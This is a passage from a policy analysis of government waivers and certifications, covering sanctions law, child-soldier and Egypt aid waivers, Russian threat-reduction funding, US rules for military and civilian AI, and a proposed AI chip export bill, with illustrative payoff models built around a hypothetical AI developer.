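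A waiver's standard is the test that the official must claim to have met. The plain "national interest" is a weak standard. Joe Biden cited it for Egypt in his 2023 *Presidential Determination and Certification With Respect to the Child Soldiers Prevention Act*, under a law that restricts military aid to governments that use child soldiers. "National interest" can include trade or diplomacy, while "national security" should rule out a waiver granted only to help exporters. A waiver for arms sales to state sponsors of terrorism must be "essential to the national security interests" of the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010). The 2015 Iran law uses "vital", which is about as strong as "essential".

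These adjectives probably restrain officials less than they seem to, because the official who wants the waiver also decides whether they apply. A factual standard is easier to challenge. Under the missile-export sanctions, for example, the president may waive a penalty if the violator is the only source of a product essential to national security. Critics could try to disprove that claim by finding another supplier. An AI developer whose model the Pentagon could not replace would fit this wording well.

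A waiver's scope determines how much of the penalty stays in force. In 2024 the State Department used the coup waiver for maritime security aid to Gabon, which left the restriction in place for other programmes. Waivers also differ in duration. The coup clause sets no end date for a waiver, whereas the religious freedom law in the U.S. Code allows an initial waiver for "a single, 180-day period". An expiring waiver, like those for Iran, must be signed again to continue, while an indefinite one lasts until someone ends it.

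The reporting duty determines what Congress learns and whether it learns in time to object. The coup clause requires the department to consult the appropriations committees before it spends the money, but does not require it to tell them which agencies opposed the waiver or to publish its reasons.

### Why Congress cannot simply cancel a waiver

Congress used to give the executive branch powers and keep a veto over how officials used them. Depending on the law, a vote of both chambers, one chamber or a single committee could overturn a decision. Hundreds of laws contained such vetoes by the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026).

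Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives then voted to overturn the suspension, as the law allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this one-house veto was unconstitutional. The vote changed Chadha's legal rights, so it was a form of legislation, which both chambers must pass and present to the president. Two weeks later the Court also struck down a veto that required the votes of both chambers.

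Congress therefore needs a new law to cancel a waiver. A president who has just granted the waiver would presumably veto that law, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can block the override and keep the waiver in place, even if every other member of Congress wants to cancel it.

Legislators can reverse this by making the waiver a proposal that takes effect only if Congress approves it. Either chamber can then block the waiver by doing nothing. The sanctions that Clinton imposed on India and Pakistan in 1998 had such a procedure. Grimmett explains that the president could delay the sanctions for up to 30 days of congressional session, during which Congress could use fast procedures to give him the power to waive them. To use that power, he would have had to certify that the sanctions were "seriously prejudicial"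 to American nonproliferation objectives or otherwise endangered security. Clinton did not delay the sanctions, so he apparently gave up the chance to obtain the waiver power through the fast procedures.

Approval takes time, a serious drawback in an emergency. A milder rule would require the official to report a planned waiver and wait, say, 30 days before using it. Members would have to pass a law to block the waiver in that time, but they could ask questions and threaten the department's budget.

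When courts strike down a congressional veto, they generally leave the rest of the law in force. A clause that allowed waivers "unless a committee objects" could then give the president an unchecked waiver power that Congress never intended. Congress could prevent this by adding that the waiver power ends if a court removes the veto. Congress still enacted nearly 1,000 veto provisions of various kinds between the 1983 decision and the end of 2013, and agencies sometimes comply because they depend on the committees for money.

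### When a waiver makes honesty cheaper

In April 1998 President Clinton told a group of evangelical leaders that automatic sanctions put enormous pressure on officials "to fudge the finding". He had a reason to exaggerate, because he was arguing against a bill that would have imposed such sanctions for religious persecution. But the Deseret News article *Clinton assails automatic sanctions* reported that he did not expect reporters to be present, which makes the remark more credible. He did not say that his own administration had fudged a finding.

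To see how the pressure could work, suppose an official knows that Alder has a forbidden system and that the legal penalty would take Alder's programming model away from the Pentagon. The numbers below measure the harms the official cares about, in arbitrary units.

- A false certificate has a 20 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the official 30. The expected cost is 0.2 × 30 = 6.
- A truthful report followed by the penalty costs 10, mostly because the Pentagon loses the model.
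- A truthful report followed by a waiver costs 3, mostly in criticism for leniency.

If the law has no waiver, the official certifies falsely, because the expected loss from lying is 6 and the loss from telling the truth and letting the penalty apply is 10. If the law has a waiver, the official tells the truth and waives the penalty, because the loss is then only 3. The result depends heavily on the chance that a false certification is exposed.

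| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of a false certificate | Choice without a waiver | Choice with a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | Certify falsely | Certify falsely |
| 20% | 6 | Certify falsely | Report truthfully and waive |
| 40% | 12 | Report truthfully and apply the penalty | Report truthfully and waive |

With these numbers, a waiver makes the official more honest only if the chance of exposure is between 10 percent (3 ÷ 30) and about 33 percent (10 ÷ 30). Below that range, the official lies even with a waiver. Above it, the official would tell the truth without one, so a waiver removes the penalty without making the official more honest.

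The example leaves out officials who would refuse to lie whatever the consequences, officials who sincerely disagree about the evidence, and the option of making no finding. When Egypt's army deposed an elected president in 2013, the coup law had no waiver, and the State Department never formally determined whether a coup had occurred. An official who makes no finding cannot be caught making a false one, so staying silent may be easier than using a waiver, too. The coup law still has no deadline for a determination.

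Congress added the coup waiver to "improve consistency and transparency", and the Congressional Research Service (2023) asked whether it would lead to "more forthright designation of coups". There is little evidence so far. The United States applied the coup restriction to Gabon and later waived it for one programme, which fits the honesty argument. But American officials took more than two months to call the July 2023 takeover in Niger a coup, although the waiver was available, apparently because they hoped to persuade the soldiers to back down. American officials had also applied the restriction to Mali, Guinea and Burma before any waiver existed.

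### What the violator expects

Alder's managers would care less about the official's honesty than about their own chance of being punished. Suppose, again for illustration, that Alder would gain 30 from building the forbidden system, the government has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, and the penalty would be 100. Without waivers, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than the gain, so Alder would expect to lose by building the system.

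If the official waives the penalty in 40 percent of detected cases, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, which only equals the gain. Above 40 percent, breaking the rule pays. In general:

highest chance of a waiver that still deters = 1 − gain ÷ (chance of detection × penalty)

Better inspections allow more waivers without undermining deterrence. If the chance of detection were 80 percent, the limit would rise to 62.5 percent. If it were only 30 percent, the expected penalty would equal the gain even without waivers, so any chance of a waiver would make violation worthwhile. A legislature could therefore allow more waivers for large training runs, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding, than for small-scale research, and still deter violations.

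The two examples show how hard it is to have both honesty and deterrence. The official who would lose 3 by waiving and 10 by punishing would always waive, so Alder would face no legal penalty. Without the waiver, that official would have certified falsely. If the penalty followed whenever somebody exposed the lie, Alder's expected penalty would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, far less than its gain of 30. In this case the waiver gives up a threat that was already too weak to deter Alder and adds a truthful finding, which customers and other governments can act on even if the official does not.

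Congress could restore the threat by choosing a penalty that hurts Alder much more than it hurts the government. Suppose a ban on new contracts that left existing ones in place would mean a loss of 70 for Alder but only 2 for the official. The official would now rather apply the penalty than waive it or lie, and Alder would face an expected loss of 0.5 × 70 = 35. The penalty is smaller, but it deters Alder because the official would be willing to apply it. Representative Leach preferred a partial cut in aid to Pakistan for similar reasons.

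Waivers can also serve as bargaining chips, since a president can offer to waive a penalty if the other side changes its conduct. In 1998 Stuart Eizenstat, an under secretary of state, told senators that the power to waive sanctions had been a defining factor in how effective laws aimed at foreign investment in Cuba, Iran and Libya were, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions*. But an offer to waive a penalty is weak if the other side expects the waiver anyway.

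Saudi Arabia's case suggests that a government can keep receiving waivers even when it makes little progress on the changes it agreed to. In 2006 the State Department waived religious freedom sanctions indefinitely after the Saudi government agreed to changes such as revising intolerant textbooks. By 2014 there had been only marginal gains, according to a US government commission's report quoted in The Christian Post's *State Dept fails to sanction religious freedom violators*. The department granted another waiver that year, this time citing "important national interests".

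### Russia and the missing waiver of 2002

In 1991 Congress began funding work to secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the former Soviet Union, under a programme now called Cooperative Threat Reduction. Before a country could receive the money, the president had to certify that it was "committed to" six things, including obeying arms control agreements and respecting human rights. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that several similar programmes had a national security waiver but this one did not.

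The Clinton administration certified Russia every year, including on 20 January 2001, its last day in office, despite doubts about whether Russia was obeying the bans on chemical and biological weapons. These certifications may not have been false, though they resemble the false certificate in the example. The Congressional Research Service (2009) notes that being "committed to" a policy can require less than following it, and that President Boris Yeltsin had given verbal assurances. Elisa Harris, a former Clinton official, said that all the relevant agencies had judged Russia to be committed. The loose wording let Clinton continue the funding without clearly lying.

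George W. Bush's administration used the same information in early 2002 and refused to certify. Officials complained of poor access to Russia's military biological facilities and doubted that Russia had declared all its chemical weapons (Bleek, *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance*, 2002). Existing contracts could continue, but the affected departments could not commit new money. The Carnegie Endowment (2002) warned that this would block new contracts to secure warheads and dismantle submarines and missiles. The penalty for Russia's suspected weapons therefore slowed work that made its arsenal less dangerous.

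Bush's refusal need not contradict the honesty argument. He made an unwelcome finding without having a waiver, but he had good reason to expect one. His administration told key members of Congress about the refusal in mid-March, asked for waiver authority on 21 March, and informed Moscow only in early April. If it expected the freeze to be short, an honest finding would have seemed less damaging.

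The change of president probably mattered more than the hope of a waiver. Neither administration had a waiver when it made its decision, and the two reached opposite conclusions from the same information. Bush's officials may have distrusted Russia more, or worried less about interrupting the programme.

Congress granted a waiver power that summer, and Bush used it on 7 August. This released more than $300 million, according to Boyd's *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding* (2002). Bush's *Presidential Determination on Waiver of Restrictions on Assistance to Russia* (2002) consists of one sentence of certification and an instruction to send it to Congress. It describes the waiver as "important to the national security interests of the United States" but does not mention chemical or biological weapons, so someone reading it alone would not learn what Russia had allegedly done.

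Later that year Congress let Bush waive the conditions for three more fiscal years, but this time it required him to explain why he could not certify Russia and why the waiver served national security, according to the Arms Control Association's *President Gains Permanent CTR Waiver Power*. Of these laws, this one comes closest to the honest waiver in the example, because the president could not get the money without putting the problem on record.

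Members of Congress disagreed about whether Russia should get the money. Senator Jesse Helms argued that American aid made no sense if it freed Russian funds for illicit weapons. Representative John Spratt, quoted in Kucia's *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction* (2002), replied that there was "nothing to be lost" in destroying chemical weapons, whether or not Russia had declared them all. The Bush administration defended keeping both the conditions and the waiver because together they let it hold Russia to a high standard without stopping the work.

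Russia denied the charges and complained that it had received no "concrete facts". There is little sign that the pressure changed Russia's conduct, and in 2024 the State Department still judged that it had an offensive biological weapons programme. But this case provides little evidence about how waivers affect deterrence, because the penalty was badly suited to deterring Russia in the first place.

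Congress made the waiver power permanent at the end of 2005. In August 2007 it removed the certification condition from the main threat-reduction law, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2007). The president no longer had to explain each year under this programme why he could not certify Russia, although the State Department's general compliance report continued. When officials need a waiver every year, legislators can come to see the condition as pointless, and if they repeal it, the honest finding that it was not met may disappear with it.

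### Five ways to limit waivers

Congress could require a published finding before any waiver. Bush's determination of August 2002 lacked one. The religious freedom law comes close to this, because the State Department first names countries that commit or tolerate "particularly severe" violations and then chooses a response. In December 2023 it named Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, both American partners, and waived the penalties for both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025). In the example, publication might raise the downside of a waiver from 3 to 5, because it embarrasses a partner, but that is still less than the 6 for a false certificate.

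The weakness is that officials may not publish anything. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that by June 2026 the State Department had not released the religious freedom reports due around May 2025 and May 2026. A deadline needs a consequence, such as a penalty that begins automatically if officials publish no finding. The official in the example would then lose 10 by staying silent, the same as by telling the truth and punishing Alder.

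A separate fact-finder would make false findings easier to expose. The US Commission on International Religious Freedom (USCIRF) publishes its own list of the worst violators, independently of the State Department. USCIRF's *2026 Recommendations* (2026) lists 18 countries, five of which the department had not designated. The commission may apply the law more broadly, or the department may be protecting friendly governments, but readers can see the disagreement and ask about it. If a similar body raised the chance of exposure in the example from 20 to 50 percent, the official's expected loss from a false certificate would be 15, and the official would tell the truth even without a waiver.

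Congress could not control such a body and also let it make the final decision. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove, decide on budget cuts that the president had to carry out. An AI inspectorate answerable to Congress could publish a finding that Alder had broken the limit, but an executive official would have to impose the penalty.

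Disclosing dissent is an easier way to raise the chance that a lie is exposed. The official's report would have to state which agencies disagreed with the finding and why, with secret details in an annex. With such a report, members of Congress could have checked Harris's account that every relevant agency supported certifying Russia. Even a rise in the chance of exposure from 20 to 35 percent would bring the loss from lying to 10.5, just above the loss from truth and punishment. However, senior officials might press analysts to settle their differences before recording them. Protecting analysts who refuse would help, as Richard Barlow's experience at the Pentagon suggests.

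Expiry dates mainly help deterrence. Suppose an official has an 80 percent chance of granting a waiver each time. With a permanent waiver, Alder would face only a 20 percent chance of punishment after detection. If the waiver expired every year, Alder would have about a 33 percent chance of receiving five in a row, which is below the 40 percent limit in the example. This assumes that each decision is independent and that a late penalty hurts as much as an early one. In practice, renewals can become routine, so the benefit is probably smaller.

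Short waivers also disrupt useful work. Bush's August 2002 waiver left less than two months to commit the released money before the fiscal year ended. Congress can put the expiry date on the power to waive instead of on each waiver, as it did with the three-year authority for Russia. When that power expires, the president needs a new law to keep issuing waivers, which gives Congress back some of the influence it lost in *Chadha*.

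Standards that rise with each renewal pose a greater risk to honesty than the other limits do. The religious freedom law has a mild version of such a standard. For the first 180 days, the president can justify a waiver by claiming that it would further the law's purposes. After that, he must report that the violations have stopped or that the national interest requires the waiver, according to PolicyRisk's *Presidential waiver* (2026). A stricter law might require an "important" interest the first year, an "essential" one the next and a "vital" one after that.

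If these words have any effect, each renewal harms the official more than the last. Suppose the harm to the official from waiving Alder's penalty rises from 3 to 5 and then to 7, while the harm from a false certificate stays at 6. The official would waive twice and, in the third year, falsely certify that Alder had destroyed its forbidden system. Congress could avoid this by strengthening the fact-finder before tightening the standard. With a 50 percent chance of exposure, the harm from a false certificate would be 15, so the official would keep waiving until the harm from a waiver exceeded 10 and would then apply the penalty.

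## How often waivers are used once they exist

In the earlier example, Alder would gain by building the forbidden system if its managers expected the government to waive the penalty in more than 40 percent of detected cases. No AI law has a long enough record to show how often officials would do so. The best substitutes are two American conditions on military aid, under which officials have been deciding on waivers for more than a decade. One penalises governments that use child soldiers, and the other ties part of Egypt's aid to human rights. Both concern conduct rather than weapons capabilities, so they offer little evidence of how well an official could judge an AI system.

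### Child soldiers

The Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008 requires the State Department to publish an annual list of governments whose forces, or armed groups they support, recruited or used child soldiers in the previous year. A listed government loses several kinds of American military aid and commercial arms licences for the fiscal year starting the following 1 October, unless the president grants a waiver.

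Presidents have waived nearly all of the law's restrictions on arms sales and aid. *Data and Trends*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation that tracks the law, estimates that waivers released more than $7 billion in sales and aid over 14 years, about 97 percent of what the law covered. An earlier Stimson Center count put the first nine years at more than $4.3 billion, so the annual pace hardly changed. *Waiving Away the Problem*, by Fletcher and Stohl, counted 160 waivers and found little difference between presidents. Barack Obama waived about 94 percent of the restricted value, Donald Trump 97 percent in his first term, and Joe Biden roughly 99 percent on the data then available. If Alder expected to escape 97 percent of its penalty, its expected loss would fall from 50 to 1.5, far less than its gain of 30.

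| Year of list | Countries listed | Countries with waivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 | 7, full or partial |
| 2022 | 12 | 5, including Russia for the space station only |
| 2023 | 17 | 1 full, 7 partial |
| 2025 | At least 7 | 2 full, 5 partial |
| 2026 | 14 | None announced by early December |

Common Dreams' *For 9th Straight Year, US Grants Waivers to Countries Violating Anti-Child Soldier* (2019) reports the 2019 waivers, and a State Department notice of March 2026 reports those for 2025. The 2024 list also had 17 countries, according to the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, and Biden granted waivers that year too, including a partial one for Cameroon.

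In 2023, only about half the listed countries received waivers. That share makes the law look much stricter than the 97 percent figure does because countries without waivers are often those for which Washington planned little or no relevant aid anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2023). Eight of the 12 countries on the 2022 list were due to receive none in the following fiscal year.

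The money released through waivers is harder to count than the waivers themselves. The State Department reports what it released, but the report is due in June, before agencies commit much of the year's aid, often near the end of September. By 20 April 2023 the department had counted $57 million for that fiscal year. Air Force Times (2022) cited a Human Rights Watch estimate of more than $230 million for the whole year. The Stimson Center (2026) calls its figures approximations, and for arms sales it counts the value that officials authorised. Its method also misses any aid that officials never planned because they expected the ban to apply, so the law may have withheld somewhat more than 3 percent.

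### What officials had to sign, and whom they left out

To waive the ban, a president must determine that the waiver is in the national interest. The law as amended also requires him to certify that the government concerned is taking "effective and continuing steps" against the use of child soldiers. This second requirement probably makes presidents less honest when they issue waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Biden certified in September 2023 that every country receiving a waiver was taking such steps. One was Russia, whose waiver covered only export licences connected with the International Space Station. Russia was then in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and few American officials can have believed that it was taking effective steps. Biden would not have had to certify that it was if Congress had exempted the space station from the ban.

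Officials have also avoided naming partners even when they could have waived the penalty, since publicly accusing an ally is still embarrassing. Fletcher and Stohl write that the State Department kept Afghanistan off the list until 2019 by arguing that the forces responsible fell outside the law. Congress then changed the law's wording. State Department staff wanted to add Saudi Arabia in 2019, but Secretary of State Mike Pompeo overruled them. Iraq better fits the argument that waivers encourage honesty, because the Obama administration finally listed it in 2016 and waived the penalty.

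The department has published recent lists late. It released the 2025 list on 19 February 2026, although the list was due by 30 June 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker*. Trump had delegated the waiver power to the secretary of state in August 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Delegation of Authority Under Section 404 (c)* (2025). The waivers appeared in March, five months into the fiscal year they covered. The 2026 list followed on 11 October, more than three months after the deadline, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The ban applies to governments that the department has identified, so a late list could postpone the penalty for a newly listed country without anyone signing a waiver.

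### Whether governments stopped using child soldiers

Some governments changed their conduct after losing aid. In 2012 the Obama administration announced that it would withhold part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's military aid, and within five days the Congolese government signed a United Nations plan to stop using child soldiers. Over the next decade the UN documented only a handful of cases of Congolese government forces recruiting children, according to Common Dreams (2022).

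This is the best evidence that the penalty can work, but it is hard to say how much of the change it caused. Negotiators rarely write such a plan in five days, so the UN had probably done most of the drafting already. The threat of losing aid may have persuaded the government to sign a plan that was already drafted. Congo also remained on the list in 2026. The law covers both a government's army and the armed groups the government supports, so a government can reform its army and still break the law.

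Rwanda's case is weaker. In 2013 the United States withheld all the aid covered by the law because Rwanda was supporting the M23, a rebel group in Congo that forcibly recruited children. The M23 surrendered within weeks, but a UN-backed Congolese offensive had just defeated it, and other governments were also pressing Rwanda. Rwanda was back on the list in 2023, without a waiver, and was still there in 2026.

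Comparing countries that received waivers with countries that did not would not show whether waivers affected how governments treated children. Presidents mostly gave waivers to partners they needed, often governments at war, and applied the full ban to countries that expected little American aid. Any later difference in treatment could come from the wars or from the countries' relations with Washington.

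A country may leave the list because it stopped using child soldiers or because the department stopped naming it. Libya and Syria both received waivers in March 2026 and were absent from the October list, and either reason could apply. Burma dropped off the list in 2017 and returned a year later. Fletcher and Stohl attribute its absence to politics.

### Egypt's military aid

Egypt has received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid since the late 1980s. Congress makes part of it, recently $320 million, conditional on human rights. In the 2023 aid, $225 million depended on Egypt taking "sustained and effective" steps on matters such as free expression, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The other $95 million depended on progress in releasing political prisoners.

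| Aid for fiscal year | Secretary of state's decision | Later withheld or redirected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Withheld $130 million each year | $335 million in total |
| 2022 | Waived conditions on $235 million, withheld $85 million | $320 million |
| 2023 | Waived conditions on $225 million, certified progress for $95 million | $95 million |
| 2025 | Waived conditions on $320 million | None reported |

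The last column comes from successive totals. Sharp's *Egypt* (2023) gives $335 million for the first two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2024) gives $655 million through 2022, and its *Egypt* (2026) gives $750 million through 2023. It is unclear what happened to the conditional money for 2024.

Aid is not always paid out after a waiver. In September 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken waived the conditions on $235 million of the 2022 aid, but Egypt apparently never received it. Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, objected and placed a hold on the money, which the administration respected although it had no legal duty to. In January 2025 the State Department also moved the $95 million to Lebanon, four months after certifying that Egypt had earned it.

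Blinken's decisions test the honesty argument unusually directly, because Congress let him waive the conditions on most of the money but not on the part tied to prisoners. In 2023 he waived the broader conditions without certifying that Egypt met them, Space War reported. He also refused to certify progress on prisoners and withheld the $85 million that depended on it. A year later, when Washington needed Egypt's help in ending the war in Gaza, he again waived the broader conditions but certified progress on prisoners, which was the only way to release the money tied to it.

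The department cited more than 950 releases since September 2023, according to L'Orient Today, while activists counted at least three times as many arrests as releases since 2022. In *Amnesty International Reaction to U.S. Release of Conditioned Military Aid to Egypt* (2024), Amnesty International USA called the claimed improvements nonexistent. The releases were real, so the certificate may have been defensible if "progress" is read narrowly. Still, Blinken made the more doubtful finding about the money whose conditions he could not waive, as we would expect from the honesty argument.

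In September 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived the human rights conditions on $320 million of Egypt's 2025 military aid. His memo cited Egypt's "helpful role" since the start of the American war with Iran but did not say what the role was, according to The Times of Israel's *US waives human right conditions for over $300M in military aid*. ABC News' *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320M in military aid* (2026) describes such waivers as routine under both parties.

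Congress has tried to make future waivers more informative. Its law on the 2026 aid requires a detailed justification, including "the reasons why any of the requirements cannot be met". An official who complies has to record Egypt's failures before the aid is released. But Congress also moved the human rights requirements from the law itself to an accompanying explanatory statement, which an administration can more easily disregard.

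There is little sign that the conditions have improved Egypt's conduct. Its police arrested six journalists from an investigative news outlet around the time Rubio's waiver became public, and human rights groups say the country still holds tens of thousands of political prisoners, though nobody can know how many more it would hold without the conditions. The $320 million at stake each year is also small next to the more than $60 billion in outside assistance Egypt has received since 2024. How much aid the United States withheld has depended at least as much on its need for Egypt as on Egypt's conduct at home, so the Egyptian government had limited reason to expect that releasing more prisoners would bring more aid.

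### Autonomous weapons

The US government also allows waivers of its rules for its own AI. These waivers set aside a safeguard rather than a penalty, and the department that wants the system often decides whether to grant them.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last substantially revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that engineers have tested the weapon realistically and that it will behave as intended.

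The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the separate legal review. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attacks under an operator's supervision. A count of waivers would therefore leave out any weapon whose developers had successfully argued that it was exempt.

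The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress annually, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons it has approved and on those that received waivers. Neither total seems to be public. If the reports reach the committees, some members of Congress may know how often the Pentagon waives its own review, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust that review would not.

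The directive and its waiver are Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite both without a vote in Congress. The defence bill for 2027 could put firmer limits into law. Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that both the House and Senate versions reflected efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. A similar penalty might have sped up the State Department's overdue child-soldier lists. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the bill.

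### Civilian agencies

The White House budget office sets the rules for AI in civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-21, replaced the Biden administration's version and defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who receives a benefit. Agencies had a year to apply minimum safeguards to these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The memo does not cover national security systems, so it would not apply to most military uses of a frontier model.

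An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. These conditions are better than the child-soldier law's because the officer must give a reason specific to the system, and no one has to vouch for conduct they doubt.

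There is still little public data on how often agencies use waivers. Agencies publish their own summaries, and the budget office does not seem to have combined them into a total. The clearest numbers are for extensions under the earlier rules. By December 2024, agencies had identified 227 uses of AI that affected rights or safety, and the budget office had given about 200 of them up to another year to comply. These extensions had much the same effect as waivers while they lasted.

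An agency that reports no waivers may have applied every safeguard, or it may have classed few of its systems as high-impact, since agencies make both decisions themselves. The State Department did something similar when it left Afghanistan off the child-soldier list. Auditors would learn more by checking a sample of the systems that agencies classed as low-impact than by checking the waivers.

### The government as customer

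The same problem would be more serious if a government certified companies whose AI its own armed forces use. In the earlier example, the official would lose 10 by punishing Alder, mostly because the Pentagon would lose Alder's model. The more the military relied on a model, the larger that loss would be and the more tempting a false certificate or a waiver. Egypt's record suggests how this might work, since successive secretaries of state released the money when they most needed Egypt's help.

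Buying from several suppliers would reduce the temptation. If the Pentagon could switch to another company's model with little disruption, the official's loss from punishing Alder might fall from 10 to 4. That is less than the expected loss of 6 from a false certificate, so the official would tell the truth even without a waiver. Switching may be difficult, because engineers build other software around a particular model and operators get used to how it behaves.

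A government agency that certifies developers and also buys from them can also be too harsh. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. If the Pentagon had also been responsible for certifying AI developers, Anthropic could reasonably have suspected that an unfavourable finding was punishment for the dispute. Rivals that wanted contracts would have had a reason to accommodate the Pentagon on matters beyond safety.

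Still, it makes sense to involve military customers, because they see how a model behaves on classified work that outside testers cannot observe and may notice a dangerous ability first. A certification law could require them to report what they find but leave the decision to someone else.

Congress once made a similar separation for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety, until critics persuaded Congress that the commission could not do all three credibly. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI law could likewise assign the finding to an agency that neither buys frontier models nor promotes the industry. The Commerce Department, where several current bills would put the regulator, is a poor fit because part of its job is to promote American business.

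The military could still ask for a waiver after the finding. If the law required the secretary of defense to sign the request and name the contracts at stake, Congress could see how much of the case for sparing Alder rested on the Pentagon's need for its model.

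## Certifications for exporting AI chips

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring a government certification about AI, though it would concern foreign chip buyers rather than AI developers. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Commerce Department could not license a sale of advanced AI chips to a Chinese company until an official certified, among other things, that there were ways to keep the buyer from helping China's military. The Senate version has no waiver, so an official who wanted the sale would have to sign the certification, as Reagan had to sign one to keep aid going to Pakistan.

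Senator Jim Banks, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (S. 4456) in the U.S. Senate on 30 April 2026. It sorts chips by total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second times the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 16,000. Commerce could license such a chip after certifying the sale, but it would have to refuse any chip that scores 21,000 or more, which includes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. For data-centre chips first sold after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at a score of 4,800 or lower. This would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just inside the 21,000 limit, as it designed the H800 to fit just inside the export controls of 2022.

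### What Commerce would have to certify

The Act covers any buyer in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and any buyer elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of those countries. At least 30 days before approving a licence, the under secretary of commerce for industry and security would send two congressional committees the application, with the buyer's name, the number of chips and any conditions on the sale. The wait is 60 days in summer, when members are often away. The under secretary would also certify that:

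- The sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" for ensuring that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a listed country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, directly or indirectly.
- It will not harm the American defence industry or the supply of chips and their main parts to American buyers.
- It will not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
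- It will not harm national security.

Only the first of these is about the buyer. As in the Iran law, Congress would ask for facts and a policy judgment in one document. But a missing certificate would be less confusing here, because its only effect would be to prevent the sale. An official who doubted a buyer could let the application fail without accusing anyone.

Commerce would have to send Congress the "underlying analyses supporting" the certifications, which is much more than Congress got in Bush's one-sentence waiver for Russia. But Commerce could argue that it doesn't have to send a memo from a Pentagon analyst who opposed the sale, because the memo would not support the certification.

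The committees would also get a technical assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI and, "if applicable", an alternative assessment from the director of national intelligence. The bill does not define when an alternative assessment is applicable. This assessment would cover American leadership but not the buyer's military ties, which the intelligence agencies probably know more about.

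### The "no information" clause

As part of the first certification, the under secretary must state that the US government has "no information indicating" that the buyer has supported, supports or will support the listed capabilities. The clause covers files held anywhere in the government, so Commerce could not honestly sign just because its own files contained no such information. But the Act does not require anyone to search. Although Commerce must coordinate with the departments on an export-policy committee, which include State, Defense and Energy, it has no duty to ask the intelligence agencies what they know about a buyer.

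As in Alder's case, this wording gives officials an incentive not to look for information, and here it also gives them an incentive not to tell Commerce what they find. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the director of national intelligence to search for information on each buyer and report the result before Commerce signs the certification.

The clause is also very strict, because one doubtful tip could make the certification false. The Iran law required the president to pass on "credible" information about a breach, but S. 4456 has no such limit. A cloud company that once rented servers to a city police force has arguably supported surveillance. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and that law is arguably information that any of them "will" assist. The sponsors evidently thought of this, because Commerce must explain how the licence conditions deal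 with such laws.

Read literally, the clause comes close to banning sales to every large Chinese technology company, which some of the sponsors may want. To approve a sale, an official would have to decide that the unfavorable reports did not "indicate" anything.

### Evidence about future use

Investigators can check procurement records, patents and shareholdings for evidence of a buyer's past conduct, but a claim about its future conduct has to rest on the buyer's promises and on the government's ability to detect and punish broken ones.

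American officials would find it difficult to notice if chips exported to China were put to military use. They need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site there. Location tracking could show that the chips were still in the buyer's data centre but not who was using them, and an army laboratory could rent time on them through a civilian company. Customer records might reveal this, but they are held by the buyer.

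Violations are also hard to punish, because Commerce cannot take the chips back. It could have them delivered in stages. If a buyer had a licence for 40,000 chips in four equal batches and Commerce discovered a violation after the first, the buyer would lose the other 30,000. After the last batch, the buyer could lose only future licences, and its chips would keep working for years.

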